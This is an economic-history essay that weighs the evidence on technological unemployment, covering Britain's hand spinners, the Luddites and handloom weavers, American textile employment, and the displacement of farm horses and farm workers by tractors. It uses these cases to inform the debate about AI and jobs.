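The new machines let one worker spin many threads at once. People turned the first ones by hand, but water wheels drove them from about 1770, and steam engines later. Cotton was the easiest fiber to mechanize, so cotton spinners lost their work first, followed by spinners of wool and flax. Schneider estimates that spinning productivity rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830.

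The pamphlet's author visited a workshop and estimated that twenty girls there did the work of 2,000 women and children, or a hundred each. This estimate was probably too high for the 1790s. The author thought each machine had about fifty bobbins, so it would have had to spin each thread twice as fast as a hand wheel to replace a hundred spinners.

When the labor needed to spin a unit of yarn falls to a hundredth of its old level, people must buy a hundred times as much yarn to keep the total hours of spinning work the same. Demand for yarn grew, but by far less than a hundredfold. Cheap yarn also brought handloom weavers more work for a while.

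Workers destroyed spinning machines in the 1770s. A 1780 booklet proposed taxing the machines because they replaced workers. Schneider thinks this may be the first proposal for an automation tax. Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire the same year, but the government did nothing.

Factory jobs paid roughly twice what hand spinners had typically earned, but there were far fewer of them. They were concentrated first beside fast rivers and later in the steam-powered towns of the north. A laborer's wife in Suffolk could not take one without moving her family to a place that might have no work for her husband. Early mill owners struggled to recruit, and many took on orphans from the poorhouse.

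### How many spinners there were

Schneider estimates that about 700,000 people in Britain, or 8 percent of the population, worked as spinners in 1770. An earlier version of his study, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), put the share of women and children who worked as spinners at up to 20 percent. The published article puts it at nearly one in six.

Other estimates vary widely. Muldrew's *‘Th’ancient Distaff’ and ‘Whirling Spindle’* (2011) estimates that there were more than a million spinners by the middle of the eighteenth century. Humphries and Schneider calculated that Britain's fiber supply in 1750 would have provided enough work for more than 500,000 full-time spinners. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a million people spinning part time could do the work of half a million full-time spinners.

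The hours spinners worked therefore matter a great deal, but nobody recorded them. The economic historian Robert Allen made this complaint in *Spinning their wheels*, a reply to Humphries and Schneider about spinners' wages, and added that their output data came mainly from schools and charity projects. Humphries and Schneider answered that married women in the records spun at most about 25 percent less than single women, and that the gap would have been much larger if most wives had worked part time. This answer is only moderately convincing, because they had chosen records of spinners known or likely to work full time. A cottager who lost her spinning may have lost most of her living or only some extra money for the winter. Schneider's 700,000 is a reasonable middle estimate of the number of people affected, but it does not show how much work each person lost.

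### The parish evidence

Britain had no unemployment statistics in this period, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources that describe what work women could find. Three large surveys matter most. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young published accounts of three journeys around England, with reports from his correspondents. They describe work for women as widely available, and more than half of the places with information had spinning. Frederick Eden's 1797 study of the poor covered fewer places, and only a handful of them had little or only seasonal work for women.

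The third survey is from 1834, when a royal commission on the Poor Law, the system of parish relief for the poor, published replies from parishes across England and Wales. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women, 19 percent reported seasonal work, and 14 percent had no work for women. The first two groups partly overlap, so between about half and two thirds of the parishes reported at least one of these problems.

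Schneider also compared places that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 replies. Around 1770 all of them had work for women, only one had little or irregular work, and more than 40 percent had spinning. By 1834 none reported spinning, half had little or irregular work for women, and more than 20 percent had seasonal work. The two surveys therefore don't differ only because they covered different places.

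Schneider used the 1851 census to check whether factory jobs had replaced the lost hand-spinning work. The new machines had directly created factory jobs for less than 1 percent of the population, and men and boys held more than half of those jobs. He infers that about 7.5 percent of the population would have had to find other work.

That calculation compares shares of the population, and Britain had more than twice as many people in 1851 as in 1770. Comparing numbers of people instead doesn't change the result much. One percent of roughly 21 million people is 210,000 jobs, and women and girls held fewer than 105,000 of them. In 1770 there were some 700,000 spinners. But neither comparison is an estimate of unemployment. Schneider accepts that some of these women found work outside the textile factories, and Burnette notes that straw-plaiting and lace-making replaced spinning in some villages.

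### How far the evidence goes

The parish shares cannot be converted into an unemployment rate. A village with fifty women counts as much as a town with five thousand, and "little work" could mean anything from two idle months to ten. The sample also includes only about one in ten of the roughly 15,000 parishes in England and Wales, and those that replied may not be typical.

The early evidence that spinners found work easily is also weaker than it looks. Young recorded what he saw and what his correspondents told him, while the commissioners asked parishes directly about work for women and children, which was likely to turn up more reports of work shortages. Humphries and Schneider themselves distrust Young and Eden on pay because they found that wages in account books were about a third lower than such observers claimed, after adjusting for date, fiber, and the worker's age and sex. Observers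 who exaggerated spinners' pay could also have exaggerated how easily spinners found work. The same paper gives underemployment among women and children as one reason spinners' pay stayed low before the machines came. An older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, notes that spinners in two Wiltshire towns sometimes needed poor relief as early as 1766.

In 1834 the commission was preparing a drastic reform of poor relief, which gave parish officers reasons to slant their replies. An officer whose parish spent heavily on relief could excuse it by saying that there was no work, while one who wanted relief cut had reason to say the opposite. It is therefore hard to tell which way the replies lean overall. Verdon's *The rural labour market in the early nineteenth century* found that the patterns of work in the 1834 report partly agree and partly conflict with those in studies based on other records,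 such as farm accounts. The most persuasive replies are those in which respondents mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked, though some of these were nostalgic.

Several other changes reduced women's work over the same years. Part of the wool industry moved from the south and east to Yorkshire. By the early 1780s, Manchester's manufacturers imported almost all their linen yarn, which took work from British flax spinners even without machines. Demand for labor on grain farms fell. Enclosure, which turned common land into private farms, took away grazing and firewood that women had used to help support their families, according to the introduction to Pinchbeck's *Women workers and the Industrial Revolution, 1750-1850*. Smith's *Labor shortages and industrial advancement* (2026) describes research showing that wartime labor shortages pushed English farmers to adopt labor-saving machines,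 which would have left less farm work once the soldiers came home.

Eden's survey makes these other causes harder to dismiss. Mechanization had been under way for more than twenty years by 1797, yet he found few places short of work. This may be because wool and flax spinning mechanized later, or because he visited fewer places. Either way, most of the recorded decline took place between 1797 and 1834, when farming was also changing quickly. There is no comparison group of parishes that kept hand spinning, because factory yarn had replaced it everywhere by the 1830s. A better test would check whether women in cotton-spinning districts ran short of work before women in wool-spinning ones, because cotton spinning mechanized first.

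Despite these doubts, the evidence that machines destroyed hand spinning is very strong. No other change on this list could have removed it from every matched parish. It is much less clear how much of the general shortage of women's work in 1834 was due to the loss of spinning. Because spinning had filled the months when farms needed few workers, its loss would produce the seasonal idleness that many parishes reported, but so would a fall in winter farm work.

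### Mokyr's doubt

Many economists doubt that technology has ever caused mass job loss and long-term unemployment. Schneider names Joel Mokyr, an economic historian and Nobel laureate, as one of them. Skeptics point out that people had similar fears in the 1960s, but unemployment in rich countries did not obviously rise. There is also little quantitative evidence of technological unemployment from the Industrial Revolution. Schneider and Vipond cite Mokyr and his co-authors as doubting that substantial, sustained job destruction happened then.

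Schneider replies that the numbers are missing because nobody collected them, and that the written sources show widespread unemployment and underemployment lasting into at least the 1830s. He is right that evidence from the 1960s is of little use for judging the 1790s. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something has never happened, and the spinners are a serious candidate.

Whether the hand spinners qualify depends partly on what counts as unemployment. Nobody can show that Britain had a high national unemployment rate in 1834. If the term includes underemployment, as it does here, Schneider has a good case, though the uncertainty about other causes remains. A woman who lost her spinning work at 25 in 1785 would have been 74 in 1834, so by then the shortage of work mostly affected her daughters and granddaughters. Schneider therefore also has to explain why no other employers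 moved in to hire them over half a century. Humphries and Schneider answer that the new jobs were too few, too far away and unsuited to families. This is plausible, but no one has followed individual spinners to find out what they did next.

Schneider does not present the case as typical. Spinning employed an unusually large share of the population, and few machines have raised productivity so much. He says that most new technologies have caused far less disruption, although he and a colleague, Jonathan Jayes, have found other notable cases, some of which led to long-term unemployment. The spinners' case therefore shows that lasting harm is possible, but not how common it is.

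### Why historians overlooked the spinners

Schneider gives three reasons why economists and most economic historians paid little attention to the spinners. The first is that historians have underestimated women's work. A woman who spun in winter, weeded in spring and helped with the harvest had no single occupation for a clerk to record, and fewer documents about such work survive. The economic historian J. H. Clapham acknowledged the loss of home spinning in 1926, but claimed without evidence that other rural work had replaced it and that only some widows and others who lived by spinning suffered badly. Later debates about living standards focused on unemployment among men.

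Schneider's second reason is that some scholars have argued that women left paid work voluntarily because they preferred housework or leisure. The parish replies count against that view, since they describe a shortage of work, not of willing women. Humphries and Schneider add that families came to depend on the husband's wage before men's wages had risen enough to support a household, and many had to turn to parish relief. Schneider suggests that the loss of spinning also helps explain why women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. That is a lot to attribute to one occupation, given how much else changed in women's lives over 150 years.

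His third reason is that economic historians had no statistics, so they did not try to measure the loss, and few considered systematically counting what written sources said about work. Gender historians had described the spinners' unemployment for decades, but without figures it stayed out of the quantitative debate.

Sarah O'Connor brought the episode into the debate about AI in a June 2026 Financial Times column, *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, which cited Schneider's article as an example of what total employment figures can hide. Modern statistics would capture much more than those of 1800, but they still don't capture this kind of work well. A freelance translator who loses most of her assignments to AI but keeps a few hours a week still counts as employed in a standard labor survey.

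## Handloom weavers, the power loom and the Luddites

The machines that replaced hand spinning at first made handloom weavers prosperous. These weavers made cloth from yarn in their own cottages, and merchants needed many more of them once yarn became cheap. The weavers later fell into poverty, and the usual explanation is the power loom, a steam-powered factory loom.

The power loom was in dispute in only one of the three regions where the Luddites, who broke machines in the 1810s, were active, but writers often merge them with the handloom weavers. Liu (2025), in a paper on technology and the demand for labor, describes the Luddites of 1811 as skilled weavers and textile workers worried about unskilled laborers on "the new looms", which is true of only some of them. American cotton mills are a separate case, because weaving jobs there grew for decades alongside the power loom.

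### Who the Luddites were

The Luddites took their name from Ned Ludd, an invented leader whose name appeared on their threatening letters. They started breaking machines in March 1811 in Arnold, a village near Nottingham. These first Luddites were framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-operated frames. The stocking frame was about two centuries old by then, according to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*.

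The knitters objected to some employers using a wider version of the frame to make flat fabric that workers could cut up and sew into cheap stockings. They had long accepted wide frames for other products (Randall 2006, *‘Engines of Mischief’*). Making stockings on them took less skill, so employers could hire women and apprentices, and knitters thought the poor quality would ruin the trade's reputation. They were also angry about falling piece rates. When Luddites broke into a house in Bulwell in November 1811, they smashed the wide frames and left the standard ones alone.

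In Yorkshire the Luddites were mostly croppers, who trimmed the surface of woolen cloth with hand shears weighing 40 or 50 pounds. The shearing frame mechanized that task and threatened to destroy their trade. Of all the Luddites, the croppers come closest to the popular image of skilled workers fighting a machine that could replace them. They wrecked many small workshops in early 1812, failed to take a fortified mill at Rawfolds, and shot and killed the mill owner William Horsfall.

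Luddites attacked power looms only in Lancashire and Cheshire. In April 1812 a crowd of more than 3,000 destroyed looms at a mill near Stockport. Ten days later rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 power looms, some 7 percent of Britain's total.

Stocking knitters probably accounted for more Luddite incidents than any other group. In *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire framework knitters*, Roberts (2017) counted 151 reported incidents in the East Midlands in the two main waves up to February 1812, 124 of them in Nottinghamshire. The Lancashire crowds were much larger, but they included spinners, miners and people protesting food prices as well as weavers.

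The Luddites had grievances besides machines, and Binfield (2004) doubts that machines were the main one. Britain's wartime trade restrictions, the Orders in Council, had cut off foreign markets. The United States retaliated in 1809 by closing its ports to British ships, and the harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor. Binfield points out that the attacks died down after the government withdrew the Orders, food prices eased and some employers made concessions on pay. The timing suggests that these other grievances mattered, but the government had also sent in spies and thousands of troops and made frame-breaking punishable by death, which would have discouraged people whatever their motives. Knitters broke frames again in 1814 and 1816. The next big attack on power looms came in 1826, during a financial crisis, when many times more power looms were in use.

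### How cheap yarn led to the power loom

Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, argues that the weavers' prosperity led to their ruin. Spinning mills flooded the market with cheap yarn in the 1780s, and the number of cotton weavers rose from about 37,000 in 1780 to 95,000 in 1792. Their pay rose later. Around 1770 a weaver earned about 70 percent of a building laborer's wage, but between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned on average 93 percent more than that ratio would have given them.

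This works out to about 35 percent more than a building laborer earned. Allen also writes that weavers earned two or three times a laborer's pay. That may be true of the best years, or of a comparison with farm laborers, but not of the average over the whole period.

Weavers' high wages gave inventors a reason to mechanize weaving. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 on it without making a profitable one. William Horrocks of Stockport patented a better design in 1802. It was still slow, averaging 35 picks (passes of the shuttle) a minute, while a good hand weaver averaged 65. It could compete because mills ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hired women to operate it for less than a hand weaver earned. From 1803 a second machine prepared the yarn in advance, which let one worker and an assistant run two looms.

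Allen calculated how fast a power loom had to run to cover its costs. During the weavers' good years, a standard piece of printing cloth sold for about 300 pence, and a mill with the yarn-preparing machine could break even at 33 picks a minute. If weavers had still earned 70 percent of a laborer's wage, the cloth would have sold for 245 pence and the loom would have needed about 70 picks a minute. Power looms didn't reach that speed until shortly before 1822, so high pay brought the first commercial looms forward by nearly twenty years. Allen suggests that without the high pay, nobody would have paid for the extra development needed to reach that speed, and the power loom might never have arrived.

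The match between 33 picks in the model and 35 in Horrocks's loom is closer than the data can support, because Allen took most of his costs from a reconstruction of mills after 1815 and projected some of them back to earlier years. He has better evidence from Ulster, where linen weavers earned about a shilling a day. Manufacturers there could have woven linen on power looms with minor changes, yet still used hand weavers in the 1840s. They began to switch after the Famine reduced the labor supply and wages rose. Allen acknowledges research suggesting that the switch was slow because the looms needed further technical adjustment, so low wages were not the only obstacle. His general argument is still convincing, and it weakens the case for taking rising pay in an occupation as a sign that machines are no threat to it.

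### Pay, weavers and looms by date

The table combines Allen's estimates for the British cotton industry with average weekly pay from a series that the statistician George Wood compiled in 1910. Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) relies on Wood's series for its account of the weavers.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Power looms' share of cloth | Hand weaver's weekly pay |
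|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | none in use | none | no figure |
| 1792 | 95,000 | almost none | almost none | close to a building laborer's |
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | about 0% | 240 pence |
| 1812 | 208,000 | 2,400 | 1% | no figure |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% | 99 pence |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% | 75 pence (in 1830) |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% | no figure |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% | no figure |

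Acemoglu and Johnson report that weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, and they attribute the fall to automation. *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), a summary from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative written for the debate about AI, states more bluntly that the power loom "spread throughout Britain" between 1800 and 1820 and that weavers' wages collapsed "as a result".

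The fall in weavers' pay is well documented, but the figures are rough. They earned piece rates, their output varied, and many worked longer hours as the rates fell. Some of the evidence comes from weavers who were petitioning Parliament and had reason to exaggerate, but several independent sources describe the same collapse.

Power looms were still scarce in 1820, after most of the fall in hand weavers' pay, and produced only a tenth of the cloth. Weaving that tenth by hand would have taken about 27,000 more weavers. In the fourteen years to 1820, the number of hand weavers grew by 56,000, so a typical weaver in 1820 faced about twice as much new competition from other hand weavers as from machines. According to Knowable Magazine, one power loom could outproduce 10 to 20 hand weavers, but by Allen's figures the average loom did the work of about two in 1820 and about five in 1845.

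The timing of the fall in weavers' pay also doesn't fit the power loom as its cause. Acemoglu and Johnson's averages for the whole cotton industry imply that a hand weaver earned roughly 165 pence a week in 1815, so about half the fall since 1806 had happened by then, when power looms made at most about 5 percent of the cloth. Local figures point to the end of the war instead. Near Colne, in Lancashire, a weaving family's weekly earnings dropped from 52 shillings in 1814 to 24 in 1817. Near Oldham, a weaver's pay fell by more than half over the same three years, then recovered by about 50 percent by 1819, while mills were still adding looms.

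Between 1806 and 1820, pay and employment also moved in opposite directions, with pay falling by 59 percent and the number of weavers rising by 30 percent. This is what happens when people enter a trade faster than demand for its product grows. If machines had been taking the weavers' work, both should have fallen. After 1832 the number of weavers collapsed as well, and the power loom is the obvious explanation for that decline.

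Acemoglu and Johnson's view is defensible because a small amount of cheap cloth can lower the price of all cloth, and employers can cut pay by threatening to buy machines. These effects could well have mattered by 1820, when looms were faster. They are much less plausible before 1815, because in Allen's model the early looms barely covered their costs, so mills could not have undercut hand weavers by much.

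Allen also disagrees with Acemoglu and Johnson about when the good years ended. Allen, who worked out earnings from the price of cloth, says they lasted until about 1817. That makes the power loom a more plausible cause, since pay would have held up until looms were becoming common. Acemoglu and Johnson put the end around 1800, which weakens their own explanation because pay would have been falling for more than a decade before the power loom could have had much effect. They also quote the historian E. H. Hunt, who thought that effective mechanization pushed wages down most decisively after 1820.

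### What else pushed pay down

Acemoglu and Johnson describe handloom weaving as quick to learn and cheap to start, and the good pay of the 1790s drew in thousands of people, including former hand spinners. Nothing stopped more people from entering the trade when pay began to fall, and a family that had just lost its spinning income might put another member to work at the loom.

The trade restrictions and the American port closures badly hurt cotton exports between 1807 and 1812. They help explain the misery of the Luddite years but not the lower pay of 1820, because both had ended long before then. After peace came in 1815, the army and navy discharged large numbers of men, and migrants kept arriving from Ireland, where weaving paid very little. Some of these people took up the loom, but how many is uncertain.

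Easy entry into the trade probably mattered most. It explains why pay kept falling after the blockade ended while the number of weavers rose, and why the weavers' few victories did not last. Griffin describes a strike that won them a 20 percent raise, which employers took back when trade slackened in late 1810.

Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on workers' lack of political and bargaining power. Before 1832 fewer than one in ten British men could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. In the mills, where productivity was growing fast, average weekly pay rose only from 121 pence in 1806 to 124 in 1820. Lack of power is a good explanation for why factory workers gained so little, but it fits the cottage weavers less well, since even a legal union would have struggled to keep pay up in a trade that anyone could join.

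The economist David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery during the weavers' distress. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labor. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book accepting that it could harm workers. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably persuaded him, though they admit that nobody has found the moment when it did. If they are right, Ricardo drew a sound conclusion from a poor example, since most of the distress he saw had causes other than machinery. In an 1821 letter he remarked that machines able to do all human work would leave no demand for labor. That point doesn't depend on the weavers, and it is the one closest to transformative AI.

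### What became of the weavers

Headcount alone was a poor measure of how hand weavers were faring. Their number was at its peak in 1820 and stayed there until 1831, but by then they earned less than a third of what they had in 1806. The trade shrank by about three quarters in the thirteen years after 1832.

It is hard to say where the handloom weavers went. The historian E. P. Thompson claimed that the occupation died out as its members died, some of them early from hardship, and no new weavers replaced them. Other historians have disputed this, according to the Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’*. Factories had few places for handloom weavers. Mills employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820 and mostly hired women and children. Some writers still blame the weavers' failure to move into factories on their stubborn attachment to independence.

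Total employment in the cotton industry did eventually grow. The combined number of factory workers and hand weavers in Acemoglu and Johnson's table rose from 274,000 in 1806 to 427,000 in 1831. It then fell to 330,000 in 1847 and did not pass its earlier peak until after 1856. By 1862 it had reached 455,000, but only 3,000 of those workers were hand weavers. The same table can therefore be quoted in support of either an optimistic or a pessimistic view.

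### American power looms and the rise and fall of an industry

James Bessen, whose account of bank tellers optimists often cite, has made the same kind of argument about American weavers. He estimates that the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth fell by about 98 percent over the nineteenth century, while the number of weaving jobs grew. For total hours to grow as well, mills had to produce more than fifty times as much cloth.

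In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), Bessen explains the rise and later fall in employment by how demand changes as a product gets cheaper. When cloth was expensive, most people owned few clothes and wanted more, so lower prices brought in many new buyers. Once people had most of the cloth they wanted, further price cuts added little to sales, and each improvement in the machines reduced the number of workers. Employment therefore follows an upside-down U even if productivity grows at the same pace throughout.

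Bessen fitted a model of this kind to American textiles, steel and cars. His estimates of demand elasticity, as reported by Empirical Economics of AI, a site that summarizes research, range from 2.13 to 6.77 in the early periods and from 0.02 to 0.16 in the late ones. Suppose labor per yard and the price of cloth both fall by 10 percent. With an elasticity of 2.13, mills sell about 21 percent more cloth and employ about 9 percent more labor (1.213 × 0.90 = 1.09). With an elasticity of 0.16, they sell less than 2 percent more cloth and employ almost 9 percent less labor. If labor were only part of the cost, job growth would require a higher elasticity, as in the earlier employment formula.

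The model predicts that AI could add jobs in industries whose customers still want much more of the product, and cut jobs where customers have nearly enough. It also implies that decades of job growth alongside automation do not guarantee further growth. Bessen cites other research that finds the same rise and fall of employment in manufacturing generally, so the evidence for the pattern isn't limited to three industries.

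The model is hard to use for forecasting, though. Bessen made his estimates of demand after the whole cycle had played out, but while an industry is still growing, no one can easily tell when its customers will have had enough. Population growth also helped the American mills. The US population grew about fourteenfold between 1800 and 1900, from 5.3 million to 76 million, which would have offset much of the saving in labor even if cloth per person had not increased. To produce fifty times as much cloth, mills then needed to sell each American only about three and a half times as much. Some of those sales replaced cloth that families had woven at home or bought from Britain. Any count of factory weavers starts near zero and leaves out the women who had woven at home. As the industry declined, imports eliminated many American textile jobs, a loss that a model of demand and automation might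 attribute to machines.

Bessen's account is also about an industry, while Acemoglu and Johnson's is about the workers already in it. Britain's cotton industry added jobs during the same half-century in which its hand weavers lost nearly everything, so even an accurate forecast of growing employment would have been little comfort to them.

### Did wages in general lag behind output?

Many economic historians think that other British workers also gained very little from the new machines for decades, even as output per worker rose. Allen named this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s.

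Historians largely agree on how much money workers earned and that real wages were flat before 1815. They disagree mainly about prices, and therefore about how much real wages rose afterwards. Acemoglu and Johnson compare the main estimates of the increase between 1815 and 1851. Charles Feinstein found 21 percent, Allen 25 percent and Gregory Clark 51 percent. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson had estimated a larger increase, with real wages nearly doubling between 1820 and 1850.

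Much of the argument between Allen and Clark concerns bread. Feinstein assumed that bread and flour took about 30 percent of a working family's budget, while Clark first used 18.5 percent, partly because he relied on a political pamphlet from 1734. Allen checked both figures against the supply of wheat. Clark's share implied that people ate far less wheat than the country had, and Feinstein's implied that they ate more than it had, so Allen settled on 28.5 percent. Clark later raised his figure, but the two still disagree about the price of bread. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen, whose index looks more careful on this evidence.

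The pause is shorter on Clark's index than on Feinstein's, but it does not disappear. From 1770 to 1833 real wages rose by 40 percent on Clark's figures and 21 percent on Feinstein's, or roughly 0.5 and 0.3 percent a year. A newer estimate by Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda, based on farm wages, is 8 to 13 percent. Nearly everyone agrees that wages were growing steadily by the late 1830s.

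Allen cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, in which automation can hold down wages until enough new tasks appear, as support for the view that machines caused the pause. Mokyr points to the war's effect on grain prices, bad weather and unprecedented population growth. Cotton was the only industry in which factory machinery was widespread at the time, and it made up just 7 to 8 percent of the British economy in the early 1810s. Even counting the lost spinning work, cotton machines alone seem unlikely to have held down pay across the country.

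The average also doesn't show how far pay diverged between occupations. In Lancashire, weavers, farm laborers and building laborers earned similar amounts around 1770. Over the following decades, farm laborers' real pay changed little and building laborers' rose steadily. By the middle of the nineteenth century, a building laborer earned three to four times as much as a handloom weaver.

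## Horses and farm workers after the tractor

Some people expect AI to replace human workers as tractors replaced farm horses. American farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918 and fewer than 3 million in 1960, by which time tractors did nearly all the pulling. Handloom weavers kept weaving for decades as their pay fell, but farmers could not keep horses working on less and less in the same way, because a horse has to eat however little its work is worth.

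Others draw the opposite lesson from the people who worked on the same farms. Farming employed about 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000, yet the farmhands or their children found work in the rest of the economy. Both accounts are broadly accurate, and the outcomes differed mainly because people still had other jobs to move into after horses had run out of them.

### Leontief's warning

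The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief made the comparison between workers and horses famous. He used it in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) to show a problem with the usual measure of productivity, output per hour of labor. If tractors gradually replace horses and the harvest stays the same, the harvest per horse keeps rising until the last horse leaves the farm. Rising output per worker therefore doesn't prove that workers' jobs are secure.

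Leontief predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) that man's role as the most important factor in production would shrink, just as the horse's role in farming had. In a longer version of the passage, which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints, he reasoned that a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions.

Leontief was writing around the time of a deep recession and thought unemployment was rising from one business cycle to the next. The US rate was above 10 percent from September 1982 to June 1983. It then fell to 5.5 percent or lower in several later periods, as Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) points out, and new technology instead did harm by disrupting careers and making wages unequal. Leontief was wrong about those decades, but that is weak evidence against the comparison with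 horses, because the computers of 1983 could follow only instructions that someone had managed to write down.

Horses had also remained in demand despite earlier predictions of their decline. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an online essay that defends Leontief's comparison, gives the example of English canals in the eighteenth century. A horse could tow about 50 times as much on a canal as it could pull in a cart, so some observers expected canals to put many horses out of work. But trade grew, and the country's demand for horses held up. Railways later destroyed the long-distance coach business. The number of coaches running each day between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one in 1833. But horses were still needed to take rail passengers and freight to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and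 1901.

The internal combustion engine eventually took over all of the horse's jobs. Earlier machines had each taken over one job and made the others more valuable, so a forecaster in 1900 who reasoned from canals and railways would have thought horses very likely to stay in demand.

### How quickly the horses went

Horses disappeared from the cities first. According to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), the number of horses off farms in the United States fell 89 percent, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925, while cars and trucks were spreading. Farm horses took about four decades to decline by as much. The table gives the paper's figures for farms, with the animals' pulling power measured in horsepower.

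| Year | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of pulling power | Animal horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 4% | 11% | 21.0 million |
| 1930 | 14% | 40% | 16.5 million |
| 1940 | 23% | 65% | 13.6 million |
| 1950 | 47% | 88% | 7.7 million |
| 1960 | 72% (in 1959) | 97% | 3.0 million |

Animal power on American farms fell by about half between 1930 and 1950. Accounts in which 90 percent of the country's horses disappeared over those years overstate how sudden the change was.

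Tractors spread slowly partly because the early ones could do only some of a horse's work. *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* (White 2008) describes gasoline tractors of the 1900s that weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds. Ford's much smaller Fordson, released during the First World War, was excellent at plowing but sat too low to pass over growing corn or cotton. Plowing took more power than any other farm job, so many farmers kept one or two extra horses for it, and a Fordson could replace those horses.

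International Harvester's Farmall, on general sale from 1925, could also cultivate between rows of growing crops. Rubber tires, available from 1932, made tractors better at hauling, and a small model introduced in 1934 suited farms with only one horse or mule. Each improvement gave farmers one less reason to keep an animal. But in 1940 about four fifths of farms with a tractor still had horses or mules. International Harvester had promised in a 1915 booklet that farmers would always need some horses for light jobs, and this seemed correct for a generation.

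Olmstead and Rhode add a financial reason for the delay. As tractors spread, the prices of horses and feed fell, which made it cheaper to keep using horses. A farmer with a healthy team had already paid for it, so he compared the full price of a tractor with only the upkeep of his animals. Many farmers waited until their horses grew old before switching. The number of horses still at work therefore understates how widely farmers buying new equipment had already chosen tractors.

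Total pulling power on American farms grew more than four and a half times between 1910 and 1960, while the area of cropland harvested stayed about the same. This is the growth in demand that the Jevons argument predicts. It did not raise demand for horses, because tractors supplied all the increase. Growing demand for a service protects workers only if producing more of it takes more of their labor.

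### Why a useful horse was not worth keeping

Some economists think comparative advantage rules out permanent mass unemployment. Even if machines are better than people at everything, their lead is larger in some tasks than in others, so it makes sense to leave people the work where they lag least. The essay on horse employment quotes Joel Mokyr and two co-authors making this argument in 2015, and answers it with the example of a farmer who has one horse and one tractor.

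The horse can plow 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile). The tractor can plow 5 acres a day or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre plowed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in plowing. If the farmer has 3 acres to plow each day, he should give one to the horse, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles.

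Suppose a horse hauls 10 ton-miles a day at 10 cents per ton-mile. Its work is worth $1 a day, so a horse that costs 80 cents a day to keep is worth keeping. Then other farmers buy tractors, and competition pushes the rate down to 6 cents. The horse hauls as much as before and still has its comparative advantage, but its work is now worth 60 cents a day, and the farmer loses money by keeping it. Comparative advantage determines which task a worker should do, but it does not guarantee that the task will pay enough to live on.

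The tractor also made horses cheaper to feed, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. A tentative explanation for why this did not keep horses in use, given in reply to readers of the essay, is that feed was only part of the cost. Shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's own time did not get cheaper in the same way. Figures in Olmstead and Rhode support this. By 1944 tractors were saving American farms a net 1.7 billion hours of work a year compared with 1917–1921, and 760 million of those hours (45 percent) came from no longer looking after animals.

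One reader added that horses became less productive off the farm because towns rebuilt their roads for cars and removed the places to tie up a horse. An office worker could have a similar problem if she deals mostly with AI systems that work faster than she can read.

### Whether farm workers jumped or fell

*Engines of Growth* (Steckel and White 2012) puts peak farm employment at about 13 million, in 1910, and Olmstead and Rhode's figures imply that it had fallen to about 7 million by 1960. Cheaper food could not have prevented this decline, because most people already had enough to eat. Tractors also added to the food surplus by replacing horses, which had eaten the output of about 22 percent of the country's harvested cropland. Farmers could now use that land to grow food for people.

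According to a caption at the US National Archives, mechanization was "in large part responsible" for the movement from the countryside to the cities between 1910 and 1950. Olmstead and Rhode estimated that the tractor accounted for 27 percent of the fall in farm employment since 1910, or about 35 percent under more generous assumptions. They added the labor it saved up to 1944 to three quarters of the labor that farms saved on preharvest work between 1944 and 1959. They left out all savings at harvest time, which involved combines and other new machines. The total was 3.44 billion hours a year, equal to the full-time work of 1.7 million people.

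These are hours that farms no longer needed. They do not show whether farmhands left because farmers bought tractors, or farmers bought tractors because farmhands had left for factories. The economists Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke argue that better opportunities elsewhere did more than lost farm work to move Americans off the land.

The Great Depression provided a rough test of whether city wages were drawing people off farms or machines were pushing them off, because it removed the factory jobs. Between 1930 and 1933 the farm population rose by 2 million, to above its level at the start of the 1920s, although farms had nearly a million tractors by then. City wages had clearly been drawing people away. But Boone and Wilse-Samson (2023), in *Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration*, show that machines were pushing people out as well. They linked the 1930 and 1940 census records of more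 than 9 million men and compared flat farming areas, which suit machinery, with hilly ones. The mechanized areas lost farm jobs and residents even during the slump. Many of the people who left might have found factory jobs in better times, but instead moved to poor farms where they could at least grow their own food.

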